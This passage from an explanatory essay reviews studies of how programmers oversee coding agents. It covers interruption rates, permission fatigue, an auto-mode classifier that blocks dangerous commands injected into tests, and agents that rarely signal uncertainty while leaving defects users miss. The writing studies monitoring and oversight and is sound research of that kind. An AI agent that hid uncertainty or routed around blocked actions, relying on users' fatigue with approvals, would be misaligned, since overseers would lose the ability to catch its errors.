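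*SWE-chat*, an outside study of coding agents by Stanford researchers (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite order. It collected almost 18,000 sessions with various agents from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5–5.2% of turns, more often than it asked for clarification, which it did in about 3%. A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next. Both results may be right for different groups of users, since the *SWE-chat* sample consists of early adopters working on public projects.

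Users interrupted the agent much less often than they complained afterwards. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Baumann and colleagues conclude that agents rarely signal uncertainty, and that users typically find errors only when they inspect the output. For code, this often works well enough, because a programmer can reject a change before anyone uses it.

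### Approving almost everything

Claude Code has also traditionally asked for permission before individual actions, such as running a command. These requests resemble a risk trigger more than a confidence trigger. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval.

Most of the requests probably concern safe, routine commands, so the 97% does not prove that people are careless. To find out what people do when a command is unsafe, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured.

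Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The others failed to correct a flagged error, since they were shown the dangerous command and asked about it directly. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, which may have made them less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the result to support a product that replaces most of these requests. Even so, alarm research would predict such a decline when nearly every alarm is false.

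The replacement, auto mode, uses a classifier to review each action. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). The testers had refused only six of the 116 that it let through, so adding their review to the classifier's would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%. People were evidently no better at catching the commands that the classifier missed than tired testers were at catching dangerous commands in general.

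In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default on several of its plans. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. Manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. As with Mobile-Aptus, users get fewer requests and each is more likely to matter, but they have fewer occasions to look at what the agent is doing.

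### Two readings of the interruption rate

Many users had already stopped approving individual actions. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by the 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions.

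Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people oversee the agent. New users approve each action in advance, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If the testers were typical, an experienced user who gives up permission requests loses little protection, and may gain some by paying attention to the work instead. Anthropic concludes that oversight depends on being able to intervene when it matters, and that regulators should not require people to approve every action.

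However, an interruption is evidence of a problem that somebody noticed. To know whether experienced users oversee the agent well, one would also need to know how many problems they did not notice. Suppose, for simplicity, that people interrupt only to correct errors. These invented figures show how the same rise in interruptions could come about in two very different ways:

| User | Turns with an error | Errors the user interrupts | Turns interrupted | Turns with an error left alone |
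|---|---|---|---|---|
| New user | 10% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Experienced user who watches closely | 10% | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Experienced user with harder tasks who watches less | 30% | 30% | 9% | 21% |

Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would require more input from them. It also notes that the default settings push new users towards approving actions one at a time. Many interruptions are not corrections. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, while in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help.

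Studies of session logs also miss defects that developers don't notice. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 real sessions, but it counts a breakdown only when the developer corrects the agent or objects. A developer who accepted a silent defect would therefore look like a satisfied user in such data.

Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on the code changes that users had accepted. It found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines when the agent had written practically all the code, and 0.15 when the user and the agent had both written some. Users objected to the agent's work about equally often in both kinds of session, despite the threefold difference in flaws. The projects may have differed in other ways, and not everything a scanner flags is a real vulnerability.

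### What developers say about watching

Interviews can help here, because a log does not show whether a silent user is watching the agent or doing something else. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports how 17 experienced developers described working with agents in the summer of 2025. They rarely watched an agent while it was running, and most never chose to look at its reasoning. When they suspected trouble, it was often because a run had taken unusually long. This counts against the idea that experienced users generally replace approvals with active monitoring.

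They still oversaw the agent, though. They wrote instructions and lists of forbidden actions in advance, worked out plans with the agent, and divided work into small tasks that were easy to check. This is consistent with the high rate at which Claude Code's users reject plans. In the interviews, they talked most about reviewing the result afterwards, and one developer reported reading and approving every line.

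Others took shortcuts during this review. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, the same evidence that misled many of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants. Some assumed that the agent had followed its plan, or skimmed its summary of the changes. When the agent used a programming library they didn't know, they tended to trust it. They also found its code harder to understand because they had not written it. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company, and they mostly gave their agents small tasks, so they may have had less reason to watch than people who now leave an agent running for hours.

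Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. The results give both readings some support. Of the 107, 69% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, and 40% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Some must have said both, since the percentages add up to more than 100. The same person may follow one task closely and ignore another, and 70% said they paid more attention when the work was important or risky.

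About 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. When an agent asked to write or delete something or to gain greater privileges, 77% reported taking extra care. But 34% said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true figure is probably higher. One interviewee said they worried about permissions at first but stopped caring as similar requests kept coming.

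Salerno and colleagues warn that users may approve repeatedly because they are tired or facing a deadline, rather than because they trust the agent. This is another reason an agent should not treat its user's past approvals as proof that it can stop asking.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) used a larger survey, of 203 developers, to examine whether people who check agents less carefully in one way make up for it in another. It found that 57% watched their agent's output and intervened when needed. But 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. The survey did not test whether these developers interrupted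 their agents more often, so it does not rule out the change that Anthropic describes.

Knowing about the danger did not make people more careful either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests. The drivers who hit an obstacle on the test track had also been warned about their car's limits.

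All three studies rely on self-reports, which cannot include errors that people didn't notice. Most of the misses in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment were made with confidence, so developers who believe they step in when it matters may be wrong without knowing it. Researchers would have to check finished work for errors that users missed, and compare new and experienced users on equally difficult tasks, to choose between the two readings.

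The habit of reviewing at the end also suits code better than many of the tasks people give GUI agents. A developer who finds a defect in a diff can discard the change, but the agent has already paid for the ticket by the time the woman reads her confirmation email.
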